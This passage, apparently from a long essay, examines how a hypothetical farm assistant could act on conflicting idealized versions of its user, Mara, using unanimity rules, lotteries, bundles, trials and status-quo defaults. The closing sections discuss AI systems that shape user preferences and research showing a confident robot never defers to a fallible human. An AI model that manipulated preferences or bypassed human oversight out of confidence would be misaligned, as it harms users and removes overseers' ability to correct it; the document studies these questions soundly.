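| 5 | a | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.1 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss from overreach equals the gain from a good option, the best width is four, and the assistant pays the bill and insulates the house. When the loss is three times the gain, the best width is five, and the assistant only pays the bill. When the loss is ten times the gain, the best width is six, and the assistant does nothing.

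These results depend on what the assistant gives up each time the set widens. When it admits P5, it gives up the insulation, which has a 54% chance of being acceptable and a 46% chance of being overreach. At h = 1, the two errors are equally bad, so four procedures are only slightly better than five. When it admits P6, it gives up a 90% chance of a gain to avoid a 10% chance of a loss, which makes sense only if h is above 9.

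The recommendation to do nothing at h = 10 therefore depends on a small difference in one probability. If P6 had a 9% chance of belonging in the admissible set instead of 10%, paying the bill would be worth 0.01, and a set of five procedures would be best again. Probably no one can estimate that chance to within a percentage point.

The threshold for h also depends on whether P5 and P6 are independent. P6 is P5 without limits, so perhaps P6 deserves a say only if P5 does. The chance that neither does is then 0.6, and the insulation is worth installing whenever h is below 1.5, compared with about 1.2 under independence.

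The model also uses the same h for every mistake. If P6 vetoes the tax bill only because it is indifferent, overriding it may do almost no harm, while selling Mara's home over the veto of a procedure that belongs in the set could be a disaster. A more realistic version would let h differ between options, which is one reason to let the width of the set depend on the stakes.

### Why not weigh the options directly?

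If the assistant has these chances, it can work out the value of each option and carry out those with a positive value, without needing a rule about width. In the example, this gives the same lists as the best widths: the bill and the insulation at h = 1, the bill at h = 3, and nothing at h = 10.

Direct weighing never does worse than choosing a width, because a width only offers a choice among a few fixed lists. Direct weighing can do much better if the procedures enter in an unhelpful order. If the assistant starts with P6 and works backward, its only possible lists are "end livestock farming and sell up" and the empty list. At h = 1, the empty list is the better of the two, so the assistant misses the 0.88 it could have had from paying the bill and insulating the house.

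Defenders of unanimity can reply that the rule is meant for agents that lack such probabilities. It is unclear where the 40% for P5 would come from. Forecasters can check their probabilities of rain against the weather, but if Carlsmith is right, no comparable check would show whether P5 should count. An assistant that made up the probabilities could make almost any option look good.

This seems right but incomplete, because an agent that picks a width is still betting on which procedures belong in the set. P6 is the only procedure that vetoes the tax bill, so excluding it is the better choice only if the probability that it belongs is below 1/(1 + h). That threshold is 25% at h = 3 and about 9% at h = 10. At h = 3, an assistant that can't tell whether the probability is above or below 25% has no good basis for excluding or including P6.

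The assistant needs less information to choose a width than to calculate every option's value. It only has to know whether the chance is above or below a threshold, and a rough range may be enough for that. If P6's chance is between 0 and 20%, paying the bill at h = 3 is worth between 0.2 and 1, so the assistant can pay without a more precise estimate. Unanimity over a chosen set therefore suits an agent that can roughly rank procedures by credibility but cannot assign them precise chances.

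### Unanimity and weighting in growth economics

Economists have tried both approaches to find which characteristics of a country go with faster economic growth. They usually use regressions, which estimate how growth varies with one characteristic while holding certain others constant. Theory doesn't determine which others to include. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, collected about 60 variables that had each looked significant in at least one regression. But a variable can be significant alongside some variables and lose its significance when another is added.

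In 1992, Levine and Renelt applied a strict test developed by the economist Edward Leamer. As Sala-i-Martin explains it, the researcher picks one variable and runs a regression with every possible combination of up to three others from the pool. Every regression also includes a few standard variables, such as a country's initial income. The researcher then adds a margin of two standard deviations on either side of each estimate for the chosen variable. The variable counts as robust only if all the resulting ranges lie on the same side of zero.

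A single regression can disqualify a variable if its estimate points in the opposite direction from the rest or is too imprecise to show a direction. This is the unanimity rule with regressions in place of idealization procedures, and an imprecise estimate has the same effect as an indifferent idealized self.

Levine and Renelt found that few variables, if any, passed. Some readers concluded that they had learned nothing from all this research, but Sala-i-Martin suspected that the test was too strict. If the estimates for a variable spread even slightly across zero, a researcher who runs enough regressions is bound to find one that disqualifies it.

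He ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables, and 58 of the variables failed the strict test. Investment in equipment failed because of about nine regressions, although its link with growth was significant in the other 99.97%. A country's income in 1960, which he tested separately, failed because of 7 regressions out of 32,509. A country's area, which was significant in only 0.02% of its regressions, got the same label as these two.

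The only variable that every regression supported was the share of a population that follows Confucianism. That share is zero in most countries, and Sala-i-Martin treats it as little more than a marker for the East Asian economies that grew fastest, so the result did not explain much.

He then replaced unanimity with a weighted average. For each regression, he calculated how much of the probability lay on each side of zero, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better. He kept the variables with more than 95% on one side. The January 1997 working version keeps 21 of the 59 variables, but *No Need to Run Millions of Regressions* (Sturm and de Haan, 2000) gives the number he selected as 22. *Determinants of Long-Term Growth* (Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller, 2004) later used weights based on Bayesian statistics and found 18 of 67 variables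 robust.

Keeping more variables is an improvement only if those variables matter. Hoover and Perez (2004) tested this in *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions* by simulating data in which they knew which variables mattered. Levine and Renelt's strict test rarely kept any variable, whether or not it mattered. Sala-i-Martin's more relaxed test found the variables that mattered but also kept too many that did not. A third method, which starts with a large model and removes what the data do not support, did better than either. It found most of the variables that mattered and kept false ones at close to the intended rate.

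Weighting can also mislead. Sala-i-Martin found that four variables, including wars and civil liberties, passed only when the regressions were weighted. For each of the four, one or a few regressions fitted so much better than the rest that they received nearly all the weight, although most of the regressions showed no significant link. An assistant that gave one idealization procedure most of the weight could end up following that procedure alone.

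Sturm and de Haan thought economists should look for unusual countries before arguing about tests. Three variables had been significant in more than 95% of Sala-i-Martin's regressions, and the number rose to 13 when Sturm and de Haan removed countries that did not fit the general pattern. Some of the disagreement between regressions therefore came from a few countries. Similarly, an assistant with a short list of unanimously endorsed options could check for faulty simulations before giving up on unanimity.

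But the countries that did not fit included the seven fastest-growing ones, which anyone studying growth would want to understand. P6 doesn't fit the general pattern of Mara's idealizations either, possibly because it no longer represents her or because it has noticed something the others missed.

The analogy fails here because Mara's assistant has no data that show which idealized Mara is right. Sala-i-Martin could weight regressions by how well they fitted the data, and Hoover and Perez could compare the results with a known answer. The growth studies are good evidence that almost no result holds across all of tens of thousands of specifications. They help much less in deciding which specifications to trust when there is no answer to check against.

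### A rule that protects itself

Yudkowsky first suggested that an AI should need more agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to do more ambitious things. He changed his mind while writing his proposal, when he noticed that he was mixing up two purposes those wishes could serve. They could be a lasting arrangement to live under, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", or a starting point for working out what people would want to put in its place.

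A demand for broad agreement may suit an arrangement that people live under. Yudkowsky worried that in a starting point, it could create "inertial mud" or "require unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could move to better rules. The programmers' first attempt would then stay in force because too few people agreed on any particular replacement. He also noted that extra rules are often easier to add than to remove.

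He would be happy for people to have to compromise over rules, but not over the rules for making rules. If they must compromise to remove the requirement to compromise, they will hardly ever remove it. He therefore considered letting a sufficiently strong agreement rewrite the starting point entirely.

Mara's assistant would face this problem if it treated changes to the admissible set like any other option. Dropping P6, for example, would require endorsement from all six procedures, including P6 itself. A set that is too wide would therefore be very hard to correct, whereas a set of four could still grow if those four endorsed adding a fifth. That is some reason to begin with a narrow set, provided the assistant avoids drastic actions in the meantime.

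Yudkowsky's treatment of distant selves suggests a way to keep them in the set without giving them so much power. He imagines that humanity's far-future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. If P6 could only warn of regret in this way, indifference alone would no longer let it block the tax bill. The change would not help if P6 objected strongly for reasons nobody could follow.

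### What survives a wide set

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that even very different idealized selves will agree on something. He doubts that many of his own would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If no plausible idealized self would, devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, even though those selves disagree about what he should do instead. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

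He allows that a few selves might disagree with most of the others, which is weaker than unanimity. Even a unanimous rejection may not give an agent anything to do. Mara's assistant wasn't planning to feed her bricks, so learning that all her idealized selves oppose this gives it no new option.

The agreement becomes useful when something absurd will happen unless somebody intervenes. Even if the set is too wide for all the idealizations to endorse any improvement, they can still all endorse protection. Suppose a neighbour has started dumping bricks on Mara's fields and will bury them unless somebody intervenes. The status quo now includes the buried fields, so every idealized Mara who prefers open fields has a reason to endorse stopping the neighbour.

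One complaint about a wide set is that the options all its idealizations endorse will be trivial or purely protective. Mara might reasonably have hoped for an assistant that does more than keep bricks off the fields. People who build or hire a purely protective agent would also be tempted to admit fewer procedures so that it could do more for them.

However, a short list of endorsed options may still contain most of the value. The width model gave every good option a gain of 1, but paying the tax bill may matter more than everything else on Mara's list, because if she loses the house, she can't insulate it. How much the complaint matters depends on what the agent could have achieved otherwise. If the fields are in no danger, a guard adds very little, and the insulation that the assistant could not install is a real loss.

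### The same worry about laws

Political philosophers have argued about a very similar rule for laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that proponents regard people as free and equal, with no natural authority over one another, so a society may impose rules on its members only if it can justify them with ideas or arguments that the members accept "at some level of idealization". This debate is about many people who have to live together, while Mara's procedures all idealize one person.

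*Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister, 2011) discusses a dilemma taken from the philosopher Simon Caney. Many liberals want to stop the state from promoting one contested view of the good life, so they require its policies to be ones that all reasonable people could accept. But reasonable people also disagree about justice, including how much to tax the rich. If the requirement is strict, it rules out redistribution as well as the promotion of contested views of the good life, and the state may end up "merely protective". If liberals relax the requirement, they let in policies that it was supposed to keep out.

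Gerald Gaus, a leading defender of public justification, illustrates his version with four citizens and four possible laws, as Lister reports.

| Citizen | Laws better than no law, best first | Laws worse than no law |
|---|---|---|
| Alf | A, B, C | D |
| Betty | B, A, D | C |
| Charlie | C, A, B, D | none |
| Doris | D, A, B | C |

Everyone prefers A and B to having no law, so these two form the endorsed set, and Gaus calls them *eligible*. He also requires a law to be undominated, and then lets the citizens choose among the remaining laws by voting or another reasonable method.

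Combining the two conditions produces a set that can grow as more people join. Without Betty, both A and B would still be eligible, but the other three all rank A above B, so only A would remain. When Betty joins, B returns to the set because she prefers it to A.

Gaus uses eligibility to answer the worry about the merely protective state. Judged on its own, a redistributive tax fails if even one reasonable citizen objects. But one can treat the tax as part of a system of property rights. If everyone prefers each of several such systems to having no property rights, then all of them are eligible, whether more or less egalitarian, and a democracy may choose among them. Gaus still thinks that egalitarian states use more coercion than the classical liberal states he favours.

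### What counts as doing nothing

Gaus's reply works because it changes the comparison from "no tax" to "no property rights". Lister points out that this can justify far too much. Suppose some citizens object to public spending on opera and other high culture. If the state bundles that spending with the protection of property, everyone may prefer the bundle to having neither, so the spending is justified. With a large enough bundle, the comparison would be between a very intrusive state and no state at all, and many intrusive states would pass that test.

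The same trick would work on Mara's idealized selves. Suppose that P1 to P5 all score paying the tax bill at +10, but their scores for a marble statue of her grandfather range from −4 to +2. The statue fails by itself, but combined with the tax bill it scores between +6 and +12, so all five endorse the package. Lister's remedy is to judge the contested part while holding the rest constant. The assistant should ask whether each procedure endorses the statue if the bill is going to be paid anyway.

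Some options are harder to separate. One idealized Mara might want to cut down a diseased wood and plant a new one, but object to either step without the other. Lister gives the example of someone who accepts property rights only if the state also looks after people who have no property. Such a person has no settled opinion about property rights alone, and so could not judge them separately.

The size of the steps the assistant asks about can also decide the result. Suppose three idealized Maras want 5, 15 and 20 centimetres of insulation, and all of them prefer 15 centimetres to none, so 15 passes when compared with bare walls. If the assistant instead asks about one extra centimetre at a time, the Mara who wants the least will veto the sixth. Lister similarly argues that if everyone has to accept each small increase in coercion, the reasonable citizen who wants the least coercion comes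 close to being a dictator.

The status quo can determine the outcome even when everyone agrees on what it is. P1 and P4 reject ending livestock farming, while P2, P3, P5 and P6 endorse ending it. Since Mara already keeps animals, the assistant lets her continue. But suppose her grazing lease is about to run out, so livestock farming will end unless the assistant renews the lease. The four idealized Maras who prefer the farm without animals veto the renewal, and the farming ends, although all six have the same values as before.

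Lister has egalitarians make a similar point about property. They argue that if the government does not forcibly redistribute some of a rich person's wealth, it forcibly keeps other people away from that wealth. On this view, a state without redistribution still uses coercion, so there is no special reason to treat it as the default. Classical liberals disagree with them about how much coercion each system involves. That question would be difficult to settle by unanimity, because each side needs the answer before it can say which arrangement the other must justify.

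Lister's own proposal would require everyone to accept the reasons behind a law, rather than the law itself. If some people reasonably reject a reason, the state must set it aside but can still act on the reasons everyone shares. A review of his book, *Public Reason and Political Community*, gives the example of same-sex marriage. The state could legalize it on shared reasons, whereas requiring agreement on the law itself would probably force the state to abolish legal marriage altogether.

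In Mara's case, this would mean setting aside P6's thoughts about light and tiny mirrors, which none of the other idealized selves can share. The assistant would then decide about the tax bill on shared grounds, such as the value of keeping her options open. If the selves could not agree on a consideration, the assistant would drop that consideration but keep the option on the list.

But as the reviewer points out, people can agree on the reasons and still weigh them differently. Lister would allow the state to impose a law on someone who thinks the shared reasons count against it. The reviewer doubts that this is a good way to treat fellow citizens, and adds that religious people may feel alienated if they have to leave out the reasons that matter most to them. An assistant that followed Lister would accept more overreach to reduce needless restraint.

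### How far to idealize citizens

Public justification also requires deciding whose agreement counts. In *A Framework for Analyzing Public Reason Theories*, Billingham and Taylor list the degree of idealization as one of four questions that anyone developing a public reason theory must answer. The others concern the theory's rationale, formulation and content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* contrasts John Rawls, who seems to want something close to actual agreement, with Gaus, who asks what people have good reasons to accept. Under a standard close to what people actually think, a regime might count as legitimate even if its supporters have only bad reasons for supporting it. If the standard is far from what people think, the state can claim their agreement while they protest in the street.

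The philosophers Nicholas Wolterstorff and David Enoch raise the second worry. According to *In Defense of Idealization in Public Reason*, they object that idealizing away people's actual views risks authoritarianism and disrespect, because it forces people to obey laws they reject. The paper replies that idealization is defensible if its standards of rationality and information come from the present commitments of a large majority and are moderate, so that nobody is assigned reasons remote from their real commitments.

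These conditions would favour P4, which stays close to what Mara already cares about, and would count heavily against P6, so they would narrow the admissible set. But they would also exclude any idealized self who had outgrown a widely shared prejudice, the kind of overreach Yudkowsky feared when he wrote about segregated buses.

Yudkowsky wanted people to be much more careful than his AI would be. He thought that someone helping a friend, Fred, should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because humans are bad at such predictions and too eager to run other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky expected different precautions to apply to a machine that could predict Fred far better, but Mara's assistant would have to show that it can predict her that well before overriding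 her.

The case for giving each citizen a veto is also stronger than the case for giving one to each idealization. A citizen who loses a vote still has to obey the law, pay the tax or give up the practice. P6 will never live on Mara's farm, so although the assistant may be mistaken about what is good for Mara if it overrides P6, it does not wrong P6. Respect for persons therefore gives the actual Mara a strong claim to be heard when she objects, but it gives her idealized selves a say only so far as they help show what she would want.

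## When nothing is left, and how new options can help

An agent whose endorsed set is empty can still add options to its menu. It can think of a new plan, or it can combine or alter options that some procedure has vetoed. The simplest combination is a lottery, and there is an exact test for whether a lottery exists that every procedure endorses.

### Two disagreements and a coin

Suppose Mara's assistant has paid the tax bill and insulated the house, and admits only two procedures: P4, which stays close to her present commitments, and P3, long argument with others. Three of the remaining options score as follows under each, with the status quo at zero.

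| Option | P4 | P3 |
|---|---|---|
| f: holiday lets | +3 | −1 |
| c: reserve | −1 | +2 |
| d: end livestock | −4 | +1 |
| even lottery between f and c | +1 | +0.5 |

Each of the three options is vetoed by at least one procedure. But the assistant could toss a coin, converting the barns on heads and giving the land to the reserve on tails. If each procedure values a lottery at its expected value, the toss scores 1 under P4 (half of 3 minus half of 1) and 0.5 under P3, so it ranks above the status quo under both. The same is true for any probability of heads between 1/4 and 2/3.

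Suppose the reserve has withdrawn its offer, which leaves only the lets and the end of livestock farming. P4 endorses a lottery between them only if the lets have a chance above 4/7, and P3 only if that chance is below 1/2, so no lottery satisfies both.

We can show this without trying every lottery by adding P4's scores to 3.5 times P3's. The lets get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and ending livestock farming gets −4 + 3.5 = −0.5, so any lottery between the two also gets −0.5. If both procedures preferred some lottery to the status quo, both its scores would be positive, and so would its weighted total, so no such lottery can exist.

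### The exact condition

A weighting like this exists whenever lotteries fail. The result, which Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, calls Ville's Alternative, covers any finite number of value functions and options. Let aᵢⱼ be the gain over the status quo that value function i assigns to option j. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- some lottery, with chances x₁, …, xₙ, gives aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ > 0 for every value function i
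- some weights p₁, …, pₘ, none negative and not all zero, give p₁a₁ⱼ + … + pₘaₘⱼ ≤ 0 for every option j

If the menu includes all lotteries, the endorsed set is empty exactly when some weighting of the value functions makes the status quo at least as good as every other option. Adding a weighted sum of admitted functions never removes options from the endorsed set, so if such a sum endorses nothing, the set was already empty. The units of the value functions don't matter, because we can adjust the weights to compensate.

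With two value functions, a graph shows why the weights must exist. Each option is a point, with P4's score on the horizontal axis, P3's on the vertical axis, and the status quo at (0, 0). Lotteries between two options lie on the straight line that joins them, and lotteries over a whole menu, including the status quo, fill a shape without dents or holes. Both procedures endorse an option or lottery only if it lies above and to the right of (0, 0). If the shape never enters that quadrant, a straight line can separate the two, and it must pass through (0, 0), where they touch.

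This dividing line can't slope upward, because it would then cut through the quadrant. Its slope therefore corresponds to nonnegative weights. Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, proves the general version by noting that the quadrant extends without limit in each positive direction, so a negative weight would give some of its points totals arbitrarily far below zero.

The lotteries between the lets and the end of livestock farming lie on a line that passes just below the status quo, at (0, −1/7). The dividing line with weights 1 and 3.5 runs parallel to it through (0, 0). The lotteries between the lets and the reserve include one at (1, 0.5), which is inside the quadrant, so no dividing line exists in that case.

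The comparison has to include lotteries, because neither the lets nor the reserve alone beats the status quo under both procedures, yet no weighting makes the status quo best. The status quo is at least as good as the lets only if P3's weight is at least three times P4's, and at least as good as the reserve only if P3's weight is at most half of P4's. In *Dominance and Optimality*, Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove a more general result of this kind and emphasize that it holds only if several options together can dominate another. An assistant that checks options one at a time may conclude that doing nothing is defensible when a coin toss between the lets and the reserve would be better by every admitted standard.

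### More procedures, fewer lotteries

Lotteries are options too, so a wider admissible set can remove them. P5, great cognitive enhancement, rejects both the lets and the reserve. If it scores each at −1, it also scores every lottery between them at −1, so no such lottery is endorsed by every idealization. The weighting that proves this puts all the weight on P5. The serene Mara who minds nothing has the same effect under strict endorsement, because every option ties with the status quo when all the weight is on her.

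An added procedure can also rule out every lottery between the two options, even if it endorses one of them. Suppose P2, vivid acquaintance with everyone affected, scores the reserve at +4 and the lets at −8. It accepts a lottery only if the chance of the lets is below 1/3, which narrows the acceptable range to between 1/4 and 1/3. If it scores the lets at −16, that chance must be below 1/5, so no lottery is acceptable to every procedure. Weights of 5 on P4, 1 on P2 and 0 on P3 then give both options a total of −1.

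Lotteries can create an option that all six procedures endorse when there was none before. In the unpaid tax bill example, suppose that P1 to P5 score paying the bill at +10, while P6, enhancement without limit, is indifferent. The assistant could pay the bill for certain and also end livestock farming with a 1% chance. If the scores for the two parts are added together, the second part lowers the total by at most 0.04 under P1 and P4. P2, P3 and P5 favour both parts, and P6 favours the second, so all six endorse the package.

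It would be strange for Mara to risk losing her animals only because a version of her with a galaxy-sized brain has no view on her taxes. This is another reason to leave a procedure out when it is indifferent.

### Would an idealized self accept the gamble?

The arithmetic works only if the scores measure strength of preference as well as order. P4's scores of +3 and −1 mean it would be indifferent between the status quo and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of the lets. An assistant that knows only how P4 ranks the options can't tell which lotteries P4 would accept.

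Even with such scores, an idealized person might not care about expected value alone. The unanimity rule for lotteries in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) assumes that they do. Suppose instead that P3 subtracts 0.6 for the uncertainty of a coin toss. Its score for the even lottery then falls from 0.5 to −0.1, and it vetoes the toss. A self who judges plans by their worst possible result would reject every lottery between the lets and the reserve, because the worse result scores −1 under both procedures.

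Some objections don't depend on the odds. If an idealized Mara thinks it is always wrong to break a promise to keep the barns as they are, she might refuse even a 1% chance of converting them. No finite score can represent that refusal, so Ville's theorem does not apply to it.

A veto can also block the result after the coin lands. If the coin comes up heads, P3 still ranks the lets below the status quo, so an assistant that checks for vetoes again will stop. The assistant can act on the result only if it treats endorsement of the lottery as permission for either outcome. Mara may doubt that a coin toss was a sensible way to decide about her barns.

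### Bundles

An assistant can often do better by combining options than by drawing lots. If the lets and the reserve are compatible and their scores add up, doing both gives P4 a gain of 2 and P3 a gain of 1, twice their expected gains from the even lottery.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, studies such exchanges between people with different moral views. In one example, two people plan to spend a Sunday on separate projects. They could achieve much more together, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. They could toss a coin, or take turns if the situation recurs every week. The person whose project they choose could also redirect some charitable giving to the other's preferred charity. Ord finds that in this setup side payments give both parties more than a lottery would, unless the value of the payments changes sharply with their size.

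The same thing can happen within one person. Ord describes Alex, who longs to fly from Boston to Paris but cannot justify the carbon emissions. A friend suggests flying and paying to offset twice the emissions. Alex gets the holiday at a small extra cost, and by his moral standard the climate is better off than if he had stayed at home, so he does not have to override either of his two ways of judging.

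Bundling doesn't work for every pair. The lets and the end of livestock farming together score −1 under P4 and 0 under P3. No other sum of the two would help, because both have negative weighted totals and so any sum of them does too. The assistant needs a new option. Suppose it could restore an old hedgerow, which scores −0.5 under P4, because of the lost land, and +2 under P3. The lets and the hedgerow together score +2.5 under P4 and +1 under P3, so both procedures endorse the bundle.

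The compensation has to be something that the objecting self values. People who oppose each other on one issue may still value the same thing elsewhere. In another of Ord's examples, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign, but both would prefer that the whole $2,000 go to Oxfam. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely way for humanity to reach a very good future. But nobody can compensate the serene Mara, because she values nothing on offer. P6 does value something, but an assistant that can't understand a world of light and tiny mirrors can hardly tell whether hanging a mirror in the barn would please P6.

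Ord also raises a problem he calls counterfactual trust. Each party to a trade has to believe that the other would not have done the same thing anyway. If the assistant was going to restore the hedgerow regardless, restoring it does not compensate P3 for the lets.

This also helps to distinguish a fair bundle from one in which the assistant could get a marble statue approved by attaching it to the tax bill. Lister's remedy, judging the contested part while holding the rest constant, would block the statue, but it would also block the lets, since P3 objects to them even with the hedgerow there. A better test is to carry out whatever everyone already endorses, then judge the rest against the farm as it would be afterwards. Once the bill is paid, nothing offsets the objections to the statue, but the lets and the hedgerow still pass together.

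### Smaller versions

Scaling an option down does not remove a veto if its gains and losses shrink in proportion. Halving the holiday lets would change their scores from +3 and −1 to +1.5 and −0.5, and P3 would still object. A smaller version helps when the harm falls faster than the benefit.

Suppose Mara has three barns. P4 gives each conversion +1. P3 also gives each +1 for the business it brings to the village, but subtracts a total of 0.5 for traffic if one barn is converted, 2 if two are and 4 if all three are. Converting all three barns still scores −1 under P3, but converting only one scores +0.5 and satisfies both P3 and P4. Some other options don't work at a smaller scale. For example, a tenth of the land may support nesting birds where a hundredth would support none.

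If every procedure endorses each step in a series, the score each procedure gives rises with every step, so none can rank the end point below the starting point. Small steps are therefore fairly safe, provided each procedure judges by the same values throughout.

### Reversible trials

A trial can be endorsed even when the full option would not be. Suppose P3 scores the lets at −1 only because it thinks the guests are equally likely to be quiet, which it scores at +2, or noisy, which it scores at −4. The assistant could rent out the barns for one summer with removable fittings and continue only if the guests are quiet. If running the trial lowers each score by 0.3, P3 scores it at (0.5 × 2) − 0.3 = +0.7. P4 gives up the lets half of the time and scores the trial at +1.2. P1 should judge the trial by what it would do for the actual Mara, who doesn't know how the guests will behave.

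But removable fittings only ensure that the barns can be restored. A summer of visitors may also change what Mara wants, and what her idealized selves want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose actions can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want this beforehand, but afterwards he wants more conspiracy material. A review held after such a trial would therefore approve of the change.

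Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, works the other way. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to hate the life. If the assistant treats his later judgment as final, it will drop the project that mattered most to him, but if it treats the earlier one as final, it will keep him at something he can no longer bear.

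Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious standard called *unambiguous desirability*. A course of action meets it if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as high as the system's inaction. Applied to Mara's trial, the standard would count the preferences she might develop over the summer as well as those she has now. That guards against approving the trial only because of preferences it created, but it also means that more sets of preferences could rule an option out. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the standard.

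One could instead forbid any effect on how the person's preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples this leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. Keeping a trial short is less drastic and limits its influence, but it can also hide harms that appear later. Clickbait does well in a brief test because people click on it, but they later stop trusting the recommendations.

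### Keeping choices open

When humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, Yudkowsky wants an AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". Similarly, if an extrapolation could settle at several endpoints, he advises that the AI keep acceptable avenues open and not choose among them itself. For Mara's assistant, this could mean getting planning permission for the barns without starting to build. Selves who disagree about the farm may still agree that she should be able to decide later.

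The idealizations may also disagree about applying for permission. If P3 expects the assistant to use the permission whatever P3 thinks, it will see the application as a step towards the lets and veto it. The assistant can remove that fear by promising not to build without P3's endorsement, but the application still carries a fee. Suppose the fee lowers P3's score by 0.2, and there is a 20% chance that new facts about the traffic will raise P3's score for the lets to +2. The permission is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 to P3, so P3 endorses the application. If the chance is only 5%, the permission is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and P3 vetoes it.

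The grazing lease is harder to keep open. Renewing it would preserve the choice between farming with animals and farming without them, but Mara would go on keeping animals in the meantime, and four of the six procedures reject that. Choices can also compete. If the reserve needs an answer by June and a grant for the lets requires work to begin in May, the assistant may be able to keep only one of those options open. Planning permission also expires, and when it does, the assistant will have to pay again, build, or give up the option.

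## Deciding when no option is endorsed by all

Looking for new options takes time and may fail. The assistant then has to choose from the options it already has, using the same admissible set, even though every option faces at least one veto. It needs a fallback rule, and the candidate rules lead to very different choices.

Mara's original list with all six procedures is one test case, since no option on it is endorsed by all six. Some rules also need numerical scores, so suppose the assistant admits only P1 (full information) and P4 (which stays close to Mara's present commitments), and they score two new plans as follows.

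| Option | P1 | P4 |
|---|---|---|
| large vineyard | +10 | −1 |
| small vineyard | +2 | −0.5 |
| status quo | 0 | 0 |

P4 vetoes both vineyards, so the endorsed set is empty.

### Keeping the status quo

In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a simple fallback rule for people who can't settle on one probability for an uncertain event. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008) explains that under Bewley's *inertia* assumption, such a person stays with the status quo unless their incomplete ranking puts another option above it. An assistant that follows this rule would not plant vines or pay the tax bill.

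Inertia requires a clear status quo but no scores. As with the small steps described earlier, no series of endorsed moves can leave Mara worse off by any admitted standard. The drawback is missed chances, because P4's loss of 1 rules out a move despite P1's gain of 10.

Ortoleva derives the same behaviour by starting with axioms about people who favour whatever they already have. He proves that they act as if they had several probability distributions in mind and gave up the status quo only for something better under all of them. In one version, a person uses a large set of distributions to decide whether to leave the status quo and a smaller set to choose among the alternatives. An assistant could copy this by requiring all its procedures to endorse a change but using only a few of them to choose among the endorsed changes. This would help when all the procedures endorse many of the same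 changes, but not when there is no change they all endorse.

Preferring the status quo might be prudence or just a bias. Ortoleva cites a 2006 experiment by Roca and colleagues, who gave people a bet with unknown odds and offered to exchange it for another. The subjects tended to keep the bet they had, even when the alternative had known odds, which people usually prefer.

Gilboa and Wang (2017) partly defend defaults in *On Deciding When to Decide*. If the people who design pension forms make the most common choice the default, an employee who knows little about pensions may do well to keep it. Similarly, Mara's choice to keep animals is some evidence of what she wants, but the unpaid bill is not if she simply forgot about it.

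Some decisions have no natural default. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, compare a criminal trial, where the court acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, with a civil trial, where neither side is the default but the court still has to rule. Mara's barns are like the criminal case, because they will stay as they are unless somebody converts them. Her grazing lease is more like the civil case, because it is expiring.

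Inertia can also do badly over a series of decisions. Suppose the assistant turns down the large vineyard and then gets a chance to restore an old chapel, which scores −1 under P1 and +10 under P4. It turns that down too and ends with nothing. If scores add across decisions, committing to accept both would have gained 9 under each procedure. *Why Not Subagents?*, a forum essay, claims more generally that a system with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones and do strictly better even by its original preferences. The assistant has to commit before the first offer, because P1 has no reason to endorse the chapel once the vines are planted.

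### Stopping to ask

When an extrapolation became too chaotic, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. He wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely". He was thinking of spread and muddle, but the same instruction could cover disagreement between procedures. In the short run it has the same effect on the farm as inertia, except that Mara finds out about the unpaid bill.

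Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study when an assistant has reason to defer to a human. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best by a human's standards, which it must learn from the human's choices. It compares a new action with the status quo, then carries out the action, does nothing, or defers to the human, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

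Suppose Mara has only one utility function, and the assistant thinks a new fence has a 60% chance of being worth 3 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Building it without asking has an expected value of (0.6 × 3) − (0.4 × 2) = 1. If Mara never errs, asking her first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because she will stop the fence if it would be a loss. If she gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, asking is worth 1.28, which is still better than not asking. But if the assistant were certain that the fence was worth 3, building it without asking would be worth 3, while asking her, with the same error rate, would be worth only 2.4.

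Benavoli and colleagues prove in general that a robot loses nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, but that if the human makes mistakes, deferring is never the best move for a robot that is certain of what she wants. In their 1,000 simulated cases, a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences, and it never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate. A penalty for asking further weakens the incentive to defer. If each question about the fence carried a penalty of 0.3, asking the fallible Mara would be worth 0.98, so the assistant would build without asking. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalize communication.

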